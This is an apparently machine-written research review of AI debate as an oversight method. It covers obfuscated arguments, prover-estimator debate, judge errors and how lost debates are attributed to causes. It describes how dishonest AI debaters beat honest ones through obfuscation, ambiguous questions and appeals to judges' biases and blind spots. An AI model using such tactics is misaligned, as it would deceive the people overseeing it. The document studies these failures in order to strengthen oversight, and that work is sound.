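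The two can look alike in a transcript, since the honest debater fails to name the flaw in either case. One way to separate them is to ask whether another advocate with equal ability and time could have found the flaw other than by luck. For RSA-2048, the answer is clearly no. For the physics debates, it is less certain. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. A fresh expert might have noticed the flaws in some of those arguments, in which case the honest debaters who lost to them made mistakes.

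More computing power moves the limit but doesn't remove it. An honest debater that can check 1,024 steps will beat the ten-round argument. Its opponent can then continue for ten more rounds, which multiplies the search by about a thousand, to more than a million steps. The opponent doesn't have to write all of those steps, because the debate expands only the branch in dispute.

### Whether obfuscation occurs elsewhere

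Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, and they mention several differences from Barnes and Christiano's debates that might explain why. Barnes and Christiano imposed a branching structure, had no source text to quote from, and tested a small number of tricky questions to find the limits of the best possible play. Michael and colleagues ran free-form debates in which judges could ask questions and debaters had to draw on a story.

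Their result is reassuring about debates of that kind, because an honest debater who doubts a claim about a short story can search the whole story and soon find a false step. We can infer little from it about questions where nobody can search all of the evidence. Dishonest debaters may also have had no use for obfuscation. Barnes and Christiano found its value less clear in free-form debates because a dishonest debater can win those in simpler ways, such as by being ambiguous. Michael and colleagues recommend watching for the problem in debates on harder questions.

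They also hoped that judges would limit the damage. Their judges gave probabilities, so a judge lost in a long argument could report fifty-fifty and avoid being confidently wrong. This works only if judges know when they are lost. In the human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. A stricter judge could accept an answer only when one side has proved it. But that judge would give up much of the appeal of debate, which is that a judge can trust a claim because a capable opponent tried to refute it and failed.

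### Prover-estimator debate

Theorists have tried to solve the problem by changing the rules of debate. Doubly-efficient debate, a 2024 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that a person can judge. An efficient honest debater can then always win, but meeting this requirement takes a lot of work. A model that wrote a large piece of software, for example, would have to document how and why every part of it worked.

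Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol that keeps the shorter, branching form. One debater, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, never has to find the flaw. It only has to give reasonable probabilities. When the original claim is true, the prover is the honest debater, and when it is false, the estimator is. A debate runs roughly like this:

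1. The prover states its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is correct.
2. The prover breaks the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
3. The prover earns or loses points by betting on whether the estimator's earlier probability was too high or too low, compared with what its new probabilities imply.
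4. The prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process on it.
5. In the last round, a human judgment on one small claim takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

A simplified case shows how this blocks obfuscation. Suppose the prover defends a false claim with four steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. Under the older rules, the honest debater would have to name the wrong step and would succeed one time in four. Under the new rules, the estimator says that the claim is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one, so each step has a 75% chance of being true. These statements are consistent, so the prover can't gain by comparing them.

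The prover now has to pick a step and bet against the estimator's 75% estimate. If it bets that the figure is too low and a person then checks the step, it gains 0.25 points in the three cases out of four where the step is right and loses 0.75 in the fourth. Its average gain is zero, as it would be if it bet the other way. Because the estimator is accurately uncertain about the false argument, the prover can't expect to gain from it.

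Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two general results. First, a prover that tells the truth and meets certain conditions can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, however powerful, where d is the depth of the debate and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Second, for every possible prover, including one that uses obfuscated arguments, some estimator holds the prover's average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is how often the prover's answers are correct and η is a small error that the estimator can shrink by doing more work. A prover that is right half the time can therefore expect at most about half of the truthful prover's guaranteed minimum. If training finds good strategies for both sides, the prover should learn to answer correctly.

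### The stability assumption

The first result depends on the honest prover finding a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims cause only small errors in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the claim that most studies support a drug. Suppose 200 of 300 studies favor it. About 50 of those 200, or one in four, would have to be flawed to erase the majority. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, so ρ is 4 for this claim.

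By contrast, suppose a proof has 300 steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 1 in 300 chance of being wrong. The errors can be distributed so that exactly one step is wrong every time, and then the proof always fails. By the same definition, ρ is 300. Obfuscated arguments have this fragile form, where the conclusion is certainly wrong even though each step is almost certainly right.

The stability assumption is necessary because a dishonest estimator can claim the same uncertainty as an honest one. For example, a true claim might have 1,024 necessary steps, all correct. The estimator can insist that the claim is false because exactly one step is wrong, and give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The prover can bet that this is too low, but it will gain only about 0.001 points when a person checks the step, because the lie about the whole claim has become a tiny error about each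 step. Stability rules this out because a large error about the whole claim then has to appear as a sizeable error about some step.

An unstable argument doesn't let a false claim win, since the second result holds without the assumption. But if the only arguments the honest prover can find for a true claim are fragile, it will lose on average, even though both debaters know the answer and the honest one has made no mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't tell true fragile arguments from false ones, which is the difficulty that Barnes and Christiano described.

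The honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim it raises. An expert who knows a conclusion is right but can't justify the intermediate steps a lay judge would need doesn't meet this condition.

### The 2026 revision and what remains open

In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by their definition of stability. The old definition used the chance that one subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected one uses the chance that each subclaim is wrong, taken separately, as in the examples above. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error.

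Even in the corrected version, the claim that the honest side needs only comparable computation depends on keeping the number of subclaims at each split small, because the upper bound on the estimator's work grows exponentially with that number. By the published formula, splitting a claim into ten parts instead of two multiplies the bound by more than 80 million. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Its procedure for constructing one needs access to the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice, and training would have to find the estimator by other means.

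The guarantee covers average payoffs, so individual debates can still end in the wrong verdict. It is useful for training, where stable arguments reduce the number of debates needed. For a debate with five rounds and ten subclaims at each split, an honest debater who challenges subclaims at random might need on the order of 100,000 debates to catch a flaw once. With arguments as stable as the one about the drug, prover-estimator debate would need on the order of a thousand to give a useful training signal. With arguments in which every subclaim is necessary, it would not reduce the number of debates needed.

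Much therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law, may often have them, while mathematical proofs usually won't. They propose that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. They leave experiments with language models to future work.

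## The view that the judge is the main cause

People who blame the judge for most wrong verdicts think the honest debater in those debates often quoted the right passage or named the flaw in its opponent's reasoning. If they are right, training better debaters will achieve little, because the winning argument was already in the transcript.

Researchers can test this view by reading lost debates and looking for a sound argument that the judge ignored. They can also show the same debates to different judges. Because the honest debater's performance is the same for every judge, any difference between the verdicts must come from the judging.

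### Lost debates in which the honest side named the flaw

The clearest case comes from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, who read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, had got wrong. All 24 came from tasks without hidden text.

Half of the debates were about ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists some facts, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion about Fae follows from them. One debater defended a correct chain of reasoning, and the other defended a copy in which the researchers had turned statements into their opposites, for example by changing "is" to "is not". The honest debater only had to point to an altered statement, and the judge could compare it with the list. In 11 of the 12 debates that the honest debater lost, the judge made a logical error. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues add that the honest debater had often identified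 the flaw correctly in the debates it lost, though they don't say how often.

The other 12 debates used TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. The causes there were more varied:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | ProntoQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge made a logical error | 11 | 1 |
| Judge was inattentive, and the dishonest debater got it to focus on part of the question | 0 | 2 |
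| Honest debater argued poorly | 1 | 2 |
| Question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater used the reading that suited it | 0 | 6 |
| Judge could not settle the matter without outside facts | 0 | 1 |

The judge was at fault in 14 of the 24 debates and the honest debater in three. Khan and colleagues found that in hidden-text debates, the honest debater was at fault more often than the judge. The difference makes sense, because a judge who can see the whole puzzle doesn't depend on the honest debater for evidence.

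However, the total depends heavily on the choice of tasks. On TruthfulQA alone, the judge was at fault in three debates and the honest debater in two, and half of the losses came from ambiguous questions. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues don't explain how they selected the 24 transcripts. They also assigned each loss one main cause, while the taggers in the hidden-text studies could assign several.

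The judge was also the same model as the debaters, so these debates lacked the gap in ability that debate is meant to bridge. On tasks without hidden text, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after reading a debate than when it answered alone. It could find a flaw when assigned to argue against an answer, then miss the same flaw as the judge, even after the debater had pointed it out.

Showing the judges six worked examples did not make them reliably more accurate. Asking them to reason step by step before answering made no difference or made them worse, perhaps because a weak judge's own reasoning displaced the debaters' better reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models trained mostly to answer questions directly, and they suggest training judges for it. They did not test this. If they are right, part of the weakness they found comes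 from the judges' training and could disappear with little change to debate itself.

### The same debates before different judges

A small 2026 experiment isolates the judge more cleanly. Two copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. Only the debaters, not the judges, could read a page-long description of each world. There were three debates per question, 318 in all. Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3 8B each judged the debates.

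Without any way to check the facts, the larger judge picked the wrong answer in 6 of 318 debates (1.9%) and the smaller judge in 59 (18.6%). Both judges read the same transcripts, so in at least 53 of the 59 debates that the smaller judge got wrong, the honest debater had said enough to convince the larger judge.

The experiment mainly tested whether judges do better if they can check a few facts. The judge could ask another copy of the larger model a limited number of questions. That copy had the description and answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

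| Judge | No questions | 1 question | 2 questions | 5 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

Both judges did worse with a few questions than with none. The arguments were the same regardless of the number of questions, so the honest debater can't have caused the extra errors. In most cases where the larger judge went from right to wrong, it had asked about something true, or nearly true, that the honest debater had said, and the checker had wrongly denied it. In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but didn't say whether it was disputed. The checker should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", and the judge turned against the honest side.

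About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors were of another kind. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, found that it was true, and concluded that this debater had the better case.

Some of the harm came from the checker, which a better design might fix, and stronger judges would presumably choose better questions. The perfect score with 20 questions is weak evidence because it covers only 39 debates, and at its error rate with no questions, the larger judge would have made fewer than one error in that many. Still, the experiment shows that an honest debater can win a debate on its arguments and then lose it because the judge misuses extra information.

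Khan and colleagues found that human judges were more accurate than model judges in every arrangement they tested. GPT-4-Turbo supplied the arguments each time, so many of the honest arguments that failed to persuade a model in early 2024 were probably good enough to persuade a careful person.

### People and weaker models as judges in 2026

In an October 2026 study, Carro and colleagues examined, among other questions, whether that still holds for newer models. For each of their ten topics, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, they wrote ten pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. Someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will find the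 false statement more plausible.

The table sets the human judges' accuracy beside that of models that judged the debates without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
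| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The only statistically significant gains are those for people and for GPT-5.2. The fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model that went from mostly right to no better than chance, is also significant. The percentages for people are consistent with a group of 92, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it, so the main finding rests on a net change of 15 people.

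Most of the models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title, which contrasts people who correct their judgments with weaker models that don't, could suggest the opposite. The models probably did better because they had seen the facts in training. People had more to learn, and Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks.

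A lack of room for improvement can explain why a model stays at 92%, but not why one falls from 72% to 48%. In many debates, Gemma-3-4B started with the right answer and gave it up after reading an honest argument alongside a dishonest one. The dishonest debater was partly responsible, but the same debater model didn't lower GPT-5.2's accuracy. In this comparison, the judge's ability determined whether the debate helped or harmed.

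Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic before they judged. Among models told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The first two models became less accurate after reading a case for the truth, which suggests that the honest arguments did not help them. But the instructions asked the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The researchers acknowledge that a model that kept the assigned view may only have been following the first instruction.

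The published results don't sort the wrong verdicts by cause, so it is unknown how many good arguments from the honest debater the judges ignored. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no domain expert checked them, so some apparent judge errors may be faults in the questions. Weaker AI judges can also make use of the arguments they hear, since debate helped them in three of the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested.

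Judges who had read a debate could tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be right. Of the judges who read debates on the topic they were asked about, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Supervisors could discard hesitant verdicts, but this would leave many questions unsettled.

### How much more careful human judges could gain

Michael and colleagues' 2023 study of human debaters started an argument about this on an online forum. One reader objected to the claim that the results were promising, pointing out that debate had beaten consultancy only with human experts, and by a barely significant margin. The reader also doubted that the researchers had adjusted for multiple comparisons.

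One of the study's authors replied that they hadn't made such an adjustment, but that the human comparison was the one they had cared about from the start. The author attributed most of the gap between 84% and 100% accuracy to carelessness by judges and debaters. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged. Another author, one of those two judges, guessed that more careful judging could raise accuracy to at least 90%, after which errors in the questions would start to limit it. This author didn't have the same hope for consultancy, where many errors seemed to come from a consultant outmaneuvering the judge.

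The two judges' perfect record stands out because the other judges were right in only about 80% of their debates. But even an ideal judge, who the researchers estimate would match the answer key about 92.5% of the time, would have only a 6% chance of getting all 36 debates right. The two judges were probably lucky, or had easier questions or better honest debaters. They were also members of the research team, and they did less well in the study's other conditions.

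If better judging had raised accuracy to 90%, the study's 154 human debates would have had about 15 wrong verdicts instead of 24. The difference of nine matches the number that the researchers had tagged for an inattentive judge. Their guess supports the view that judges waste honest arguments, but most of the wrong verdicts would remain, so it doesn't make judges the main cause in this study. The first author also said that debaters often struggled to see what the best argument was and easily missed the best quotation.

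Susceptibility to bias, as well as attention, separates good human judges from poor ones. Liu and colleagues had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or padding. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. When that side was the dishonest one, the honest debater lost support even though its arguments hadn't changed.

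Only 30% of the judges who saw a rewritten debate could say afterwards which side had used the tactic. Those who could were less likely to have chosen that side (48% against 63%). Judges who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on other things, such as motive. This could mean that the debates contained the evidence needed for a correct verdict and many judges overlooked it. It could also mean that people who reason well both notice physical evidence and reach the right answer, in which case telling everyone to look for it would help less.

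Judges were also right more often when the honest side spoke first, 63% of the time compared with 41%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But they used only four stories, and the honest side always spoke first in two and second in the other two. The stories where it spoke first may have been easier.

### Rules that allow for systematic errors

More careful judges would avoid errors caused by inattention, but people keep making some errors however carefully they think. The mathematical guarantees for debate rely on people to answer small questions. If their answers are sometimes wrong at random, the protocol can ask several times and take the majority answer. Repetition doesn't help if people are wrong about a question in the same way every time. A dishonest debater can then win by steering the debate towards that question, even against an honest debater who makes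 no mistakes.

Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a way to tolerate some of these errors in 2025. It starts from the assumption that people are wrong about no more than a small share of questions, called ε, though nobody knows which ones. The debate then gains a new rule:

1. Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Before they start, Bob picks a set of questions on which he will reject the human answer. The set can't contain more than the share ε of all questions.
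3. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, Bob supplies the answer himself, and it can be anything he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors of that size. Suppose ε is 1%. An argument that depends on a single human judgment will fail, because Bob can put that question in his set. An argument that draws on many separate judgments can win if it still holds whichever 1% of questions are answered wrongly. The rule protects against false claims that exploit a human blind spot, but an honest debater will lose some true claims for which it has only a fragile argument, much as in prover-estimator debate.

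Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start and asking it whether to reject each human answer as it comes up. The copy starts afresh for every question, so it can't change its policy during the debate, and a random sample of questions shows whether it rejects too many answers. The copy would need to have worked out a good policy before the debate began, which Irving thinks could be very hard.

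A deeper difficulty is that the error rate depends on what counts as "all questions". People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win may ask them strange questions that they mostly get wrong. Measuring the error rate on the questions that trained debaters ask avoids this problem, but then there is less reason to assume that the rate is low.

One reader raised the opposite worry. The questions that matter to any particular dispute may be a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could reject every human answer that counts against him and stay within his limit. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε without known right answers to compare with. The reply was that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of the answers. Failing that, developers could raise ε until the system stopped being useful and then lower it a little,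 which would base the limit on the system's usefulness rather than on how often people are wrong.

The other approach is to change who judges. Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in a 2026 theoretical paper, which Carro and colleagues discuss, that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk. This only works if the jurors make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that when copies of one model judged together and most of them shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error.

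## Can a lost debate be put down to one cause?

Each of the three views has a count of lost debates that seems to support it. To decide between them, a count would have to show what would have had to change in each debate for the judge to pick the correct answer. An error tag is much weaker evidence, because it means only that someone read a debate that had already ended in a wrong verdict and noticed something that went badly.

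Michael et al. and Khan et al. report only rounded percentages for their tags. The debate counts, confidence intervals and tag totals below were calculated from those percentages and do not appear in either paper.

### Small numbers

Taggers marked the honest debater as using evidence poorly in 11 of the 24 lost human debates, or 46%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%. They applied the next most common tag, judge inattentiveness, to nine debates, with an interval of about 21% to 57%. If they had moved a single debate from the first tag to the second, the two would have tied at ten.

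The study's 154 human debates also shared material, covering only about 106 questions from some 54 stories. Michael and colleagues checked whether this distorted their results and found that verdicts varied about as much between debates on the same question as across all the debates. The check is rough, because few questions had more than one or two debates, but it counts against the idea that difficult or faulty questions caused most of the losses. If they had, repeated debates on one question would tend to end the same way. That leaves the judges and the debaters as possible causes, but the check can't separate them. The judge in a repeated debate was always someone new, since nobody could judge the same story twice, and the debaters may have changed too.

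Khan and colleagues tagged 57 wrong judgments in debates, and 38 of them (67%) involved poor use of evidence. If the 57 judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 54% to 78%. But they came from at most 47 questions, each answered by several judges, so at least ten of the errors were on a question that another judge also got wrong. In static debates, where judges read a finished transcript, one badly chosen quotation could mislead several judges and be tagged each time.

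The paper doesn't break the errors down by question, so nobody outside the team can correct for this exactly. If, for illustration, the 57 errors came from 25 questions and all the errors on a question had the same cause, the interval would widen to about 47% to 82%. Even then, poor use of evidence would still be much more common than judge inattentiveness, which had 14 tags. The ranking of causes is more secure here than in the study with human debaters, where it depends on a couple of debates.

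### Several tags on one debate

Michael and colleagues' taggers assigned about 58 tags to 24 lost debates, an average of 2.4 each. The most common tag is for a mistake by the honest debater, but the tags for judge errors total 33, compared with 19 for honest debaters' errors. Whether the honest debater or the judge seems more to blame therefore depends on whether one looks at the most common tag or the totals.

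Adding up the tags is no fairer than looking at the largest one, because the total depends on how finely the researchers divided each kind of fault. They had seven tags for judges and four for honest debaters. Three of the judge tags (missing a clear argument, stopping after one round, and stopping right after changing sides) could be combined into one for carelessness. Khan and colleagues divided the faults differently and counted more for the honest debater, with 61 tags to the judge's 20. Their judges also couldn't stop early. Without the early-stopping tags, the totals for the human debates would be 25 for the judge and 19 for the honest debater.

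Neither paper reports which tags occurred together, so the published figures for the human debates give only rough limits. The honest debater received at least one tag in between 11 and 19 of the 24 losses. The taggers therefore attributed no fault to the honest debater in between 5 and 13 of the losses, and no fault to the judge in at most 15.

Some pairs of tags probably describe a single event. Six of the lost debates ended after the first round. Both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so an honest debater in a one-round debate never gets to answer its opponent. Each can quote only 250 characters in its opening. If the honest debater opens with its second-best passage, planning to quote the best one next, and the judge ends the debate first, a tagger can reasonably record both poor use of evidence and a hasty judge. Either a better opening or another round might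 have won the debate, so neither problem alone caused the loss.

### Opponents who argued well

Neither table has a tag for a dishonest debater who made a strong case. Taggers who thought a false argument was brilliant still had to record the loss under another tag. They had the story and could look for a quotation the honest debater should have used. A text of several thousand words will often contain one, whether or not quoting it would have changed the verdict. The lists of tags themselves therefore favor the other two views.

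Michael and colleagues' closest tag to dishonest skill is "misled by intuition", which they define as the dishonest debater playing to a false intuition of the judge's. They count it as a judge error and gave it to seven debates. They tagged two more debates for a judge persuaded by rhetoric and style. Someone who thinks dishonest skill is the main cause could move all nine to a new heading, which would leave 24 tags for the judge, 19 for the honest debater and 9 for the dishonest debater. Nine may be too low, since the taggers were never asked to look for good play by the dishonest side. Khan and colleagues used a similar tag three times, but their definition covers only the judge's reliance on a wrong intuition, not what the dishonest debater did.

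Kenton and colleagues described the cause of each loss in their own words. In 8 of their 24 lost debates, they note that the dishonest debater succeeded at something, while they attribute only 3 losses to the honest debater. Six of those eight losses depended on an ambiguous question, and exploiting one may not take much skill. Still, readers seem to mention the dishonest debater when they can describe a loss freely.

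### The same mistakes in debates the honest side won

All three teams looked only at wrong verdicts. To tell whether a mistake causes losses, they would also need to know how often honest debaters make the same mistake and win.

The honest side won 130 of the human debates, and nobody counted how many of those wins included a missed piece of evidence. How to interpret the 11 losses tagged with this mistake depends on that number, so the table uses two hypothetical values. Its last column gives the number of losses that would have been avoided if the honest side had won as often with the mistake as without it.

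| Share of won debates with missed evidence | Loss rate with the mistake | Loss rate without it | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (13 of 130) | 46% (11 of 24) | 10% (13 of 130) | about 9 of 24 |
| 40% (52 of 130) | 17% (11 of 63) | 14% (13 of 91) | about 2 of 24 |

In the first case, missing evidence badly hurts the honest side, and better debaters would prevent over a third of all losses, while in the second case missing evidence barely matters. The published 46% figure for lost debates is equally compatible with both. If honest debaters missed evidence in more than 46% of the debates they won, the mistake would appear to help them.

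A high rate among won debates is plausible. Michael and colleagues print one transcript, chosen because they found it interesting, of a debate about a story called *The Cool War*. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. In the opening round, the honest debater quoted a report that two Cuban agents had been arrested and a cache of small arms found. The judge overlooked the reference to arms, complained that this debater had never mentioned them, and put 70% on the wrong answer.

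After another round, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the correct answer. In the third round, the honest debater finally quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car for the police to find, and the judge ended at 99%.

If the judge had stopped after the first round, taggers could have recorded an inattentive judge, a debate that ended too early, and an honest debater who held back its best evidence. Because the judge continued, the debate counts as a success and none of these problems appears in the table.

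The study collected some of the data needed to fill this gap. After every debate, won or lost, the debaters rated from 1 to 5 how effectively each side had used the evidence in the story and how well each had answered the other. They and the judge also rated the soundness of the judge's reasoning. Comparing these ratings between won and lost debates would give a first estimate of how often honest debaters use evidence poorly and still win. But the participants already knew the correct answer and the verdict when they gave their ratings, and people tend to think less of an argument once they know it failed. It would be better to have new readers rate every transcript with the verdict removed. The taggers of the lost debates also knew the outcome, so the same bias could have affected the original counts.

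### Running a lost debate again

A tag says that a mistake was present, while the dispute is about whether the mistake made the difference. A more direct test would replace the honest debater's speech with a better one, keep the rest of the debate, and have it judged again. In practice it would go something like this:

1. Take a debate that the honest side lost. Ask a stronger advocate to rewrite one honest speech, using the same source text and the same word and quotation limits. The advocate must not see the judge's explanation of the verdict, or the new speech will be tailored to one person's error.
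2. Keep everything that came before that speech. If the dishonest debater spoke afterwards, let it reply again, because its old reply answered an argument that is no longer there.
3. Show the new version to a fresh group of judges, and show the original version to another fresh group.
4. Compare how often the two groups pick the correct answer.

New judges need to decide the original debate as well as the version with the better speech, because researchers would be choosing debates that the first judges got wrong. The first judges got some of them wrong by chance, and new judges would get those right with no change to the arguments. A test that skipped this step would attribute all of these corrections to the better speech.

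Khan and colleagues' data show how large this effect can be. When they combined the answers of each question's judges, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This removed more than half of the errors, even though the debaters' arguments were unchanged. Yet two thirds of the wrong judgments were tagged for poor use of evidence. At least some of the cases that taggers thought badly argued must therefore have been argued well enough for most of the question's judges to answer correctly.

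Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling verdicts mainly corrects mistakes by judges or by honest debaters. In the interactive form, each judge's questions led to a somewhat different debate, so pooling would do both. Their test with a model as judge separates the two better. GPT-4-Turbo judged the same debates three times, with some randomness, and they took the majority verdict. Errors fell by 19%, and more than three votes brought no further gain. Since the arguments were identical each time, roughly a fifth of this judge's errors came from its own inconsistency. The 2026 experiment with two Llama judges also kept the arguments the same while changing the judge.

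Experiments that change only the honest debater are harder to find. The closest is Khan and colleagues' test with GPT-4-Turbo in every role, in which the judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote.

Removing the opponent's prose improved verdicts, even though the honest debater was the same model with the same story and was no better at finding passages. A loss tagged for poor quotations can therefore also depend on the opponent's prose. This isn't a full counterfactual test, because the rule removed both sides' prose at once, and the debaters may have chosen different quotations when they had nothing else to offer. Khan and colleagues kept free argument in their main experiments because people find such debates easier to read. Kenton and colleagues interpret the same result more sceptically. They think that checking quotations helps the judge more than the arguments do in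 this task, and that supervisors of much more capable systems may not have such a tool.

Suppose that someone ran the full test and also ran a second version that kept every speech and brought in more careful judges. The results wouldn't divide the losses neatly between the two causes. Imagine 100 lost debates, of which:

- 30 would be won with either a better honest speech or a more careful judge;
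- 30 would be won only with the better speech;
- 20 would be won only with the more careful judge;
- 10 would need both changes;
- 10 would be lost regardless, perhaps because the opponent's case was too strong or the question was bad.

Better speeches would rescue 60 of these 100 lost debates and better judges would rescue 50, so either change alone would rescue some of them. It would be true both that honest mistakes caused 60% of the losses and that judges caused 50%. For someone who wants to improve debate, these two numbers and what each change would take are much more useful than a single main cause.

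### Lawyers assigned in rotation

Courts have the same problem with advocates. Defendants and lawyers usually choose each other, so a lawyer who wins often may just have easier cases. But since April 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to its public defenders' office, and the other four to private lawyers appointed by a judge. Because the city assigns them in rotation, the evidence should be about equally strong in both groups.

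*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) compared the two kinds of lawyer using cases from 1994 to 2005. Public defenders lowered their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, the probability of a life sentence by 62%, and the expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton found much smaller effects when they applied the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment. This suggests that in those studies, differences in the cases each kind of lawyer got had hidden much of the lawyers' effect. *Measuring the Effect of Defense Counsel on Homicide Case Outcomes* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012), a version of the study in the US Justice Department's library, gives the sample as 3,412 defendants, far more than the few dozen wrong verdicts tagged in each of the debate studies.

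The researchers could measure the lawyers' effect without reading trial transcripts for mistakes. They counted acquittals as well as convictions, so they did not lack a base rate. Debate researchers could do the same by randomly assigning a stronger or weaker debater to the honest side, keeping the opponents and judges the same, and counting all the verdicts. Khan and colleagues had different models debate each other, but their tournament chose each pairing to be informative, and they used the results to rate the models.

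The 19% in the lawyer study also combines the effects of skill and resources, because public defenders worked in pairs, with investigators on staff and their own money for expert witnesses, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for funds. A debate experiment with the same design might likewise not show whether a stronger model won because it argued better or because it read the whole story more carefully. Researchers also can't learn from a court which defendants were really guilty, so fewer convictions may not mean more correct verdicts. Debate experiments avoid this second problem because the researchers know the right answer.

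### Hidden text and the three counts

The three counts differ on who is to blame, and their most obvious other difference is whether the judge could see the material under debate. The first two columns of the table use the recalculated figures. The shares in the last two rows are shares of labels, so a debate with several labels counts more than once.

| | Human debaters (2023) | GPT-4-Turbo debaters (2024) | Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters (2024) |
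|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge could see | Quotations only | Quotations only | Everything |
| Judge | People | People | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Wrong verdicts examined | 24 | 57 | 24 |
| Labels for each verdict | One or more | One or more | One |
| Verdicts with the most common honest mistake | 11 (46%) | 38 (67%) | 3 (13%) |
| Verdicts with the most common judge error | 9 (38%) | 14 (25%) | 12 (50%) |
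| Honest debater's share of all labels | 33% | 59% | 13% |
| Judge's share of all labels | 57% | 19% | 58% |

Honest mistakes are the most common fault in the two studies where the judge depended on quotations, and they are rare in the third, where the judge could check the reasoning. This is expected, because only a judge who can see the material can make up for a debater who argues poorly.

The last two rows make the pattern less clear. The judge's share of the labels is almost the same in the human debates (57%) as in the debates without hidden text (58%). The outlier is the study with GPT-4-Turbo debaters, where the organizers had dropped the less reliable judges and fixed the number of rounds. Part of the apparent effect of hidden text may therefore come from better judging.

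Kenton and colleagues also tagged losses differently, giving each one a single main cause, which lowers every percentage. Under that rule, some of the 11 human debates with poorly used evidence would have been attributed to the judge. Half of Kenton and colleagues' transcripts came from logic puzzles that required little from the honest debater. With three mistakes by the honest debater in 24 debates, the confidence interval runs from about 4% to 31%, which just overlaps with the interval for the human debates.

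A fairer comparison would keep the questions, models and taggers the same and change only what the judge can see. Kenton and colleagues came close to this with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They ran one version in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read an expert's explanation of the answer, and another in which nobody could. They didn't tag the lost debates from either version, but someone could tag both using the same rules. The questions are much harder for the debaters without the explanation, so the honest debater would sometimes not understand why its answer was correct. Taggers would then have to distinguish honest debaters who argued badly from those who didn't know the subject.

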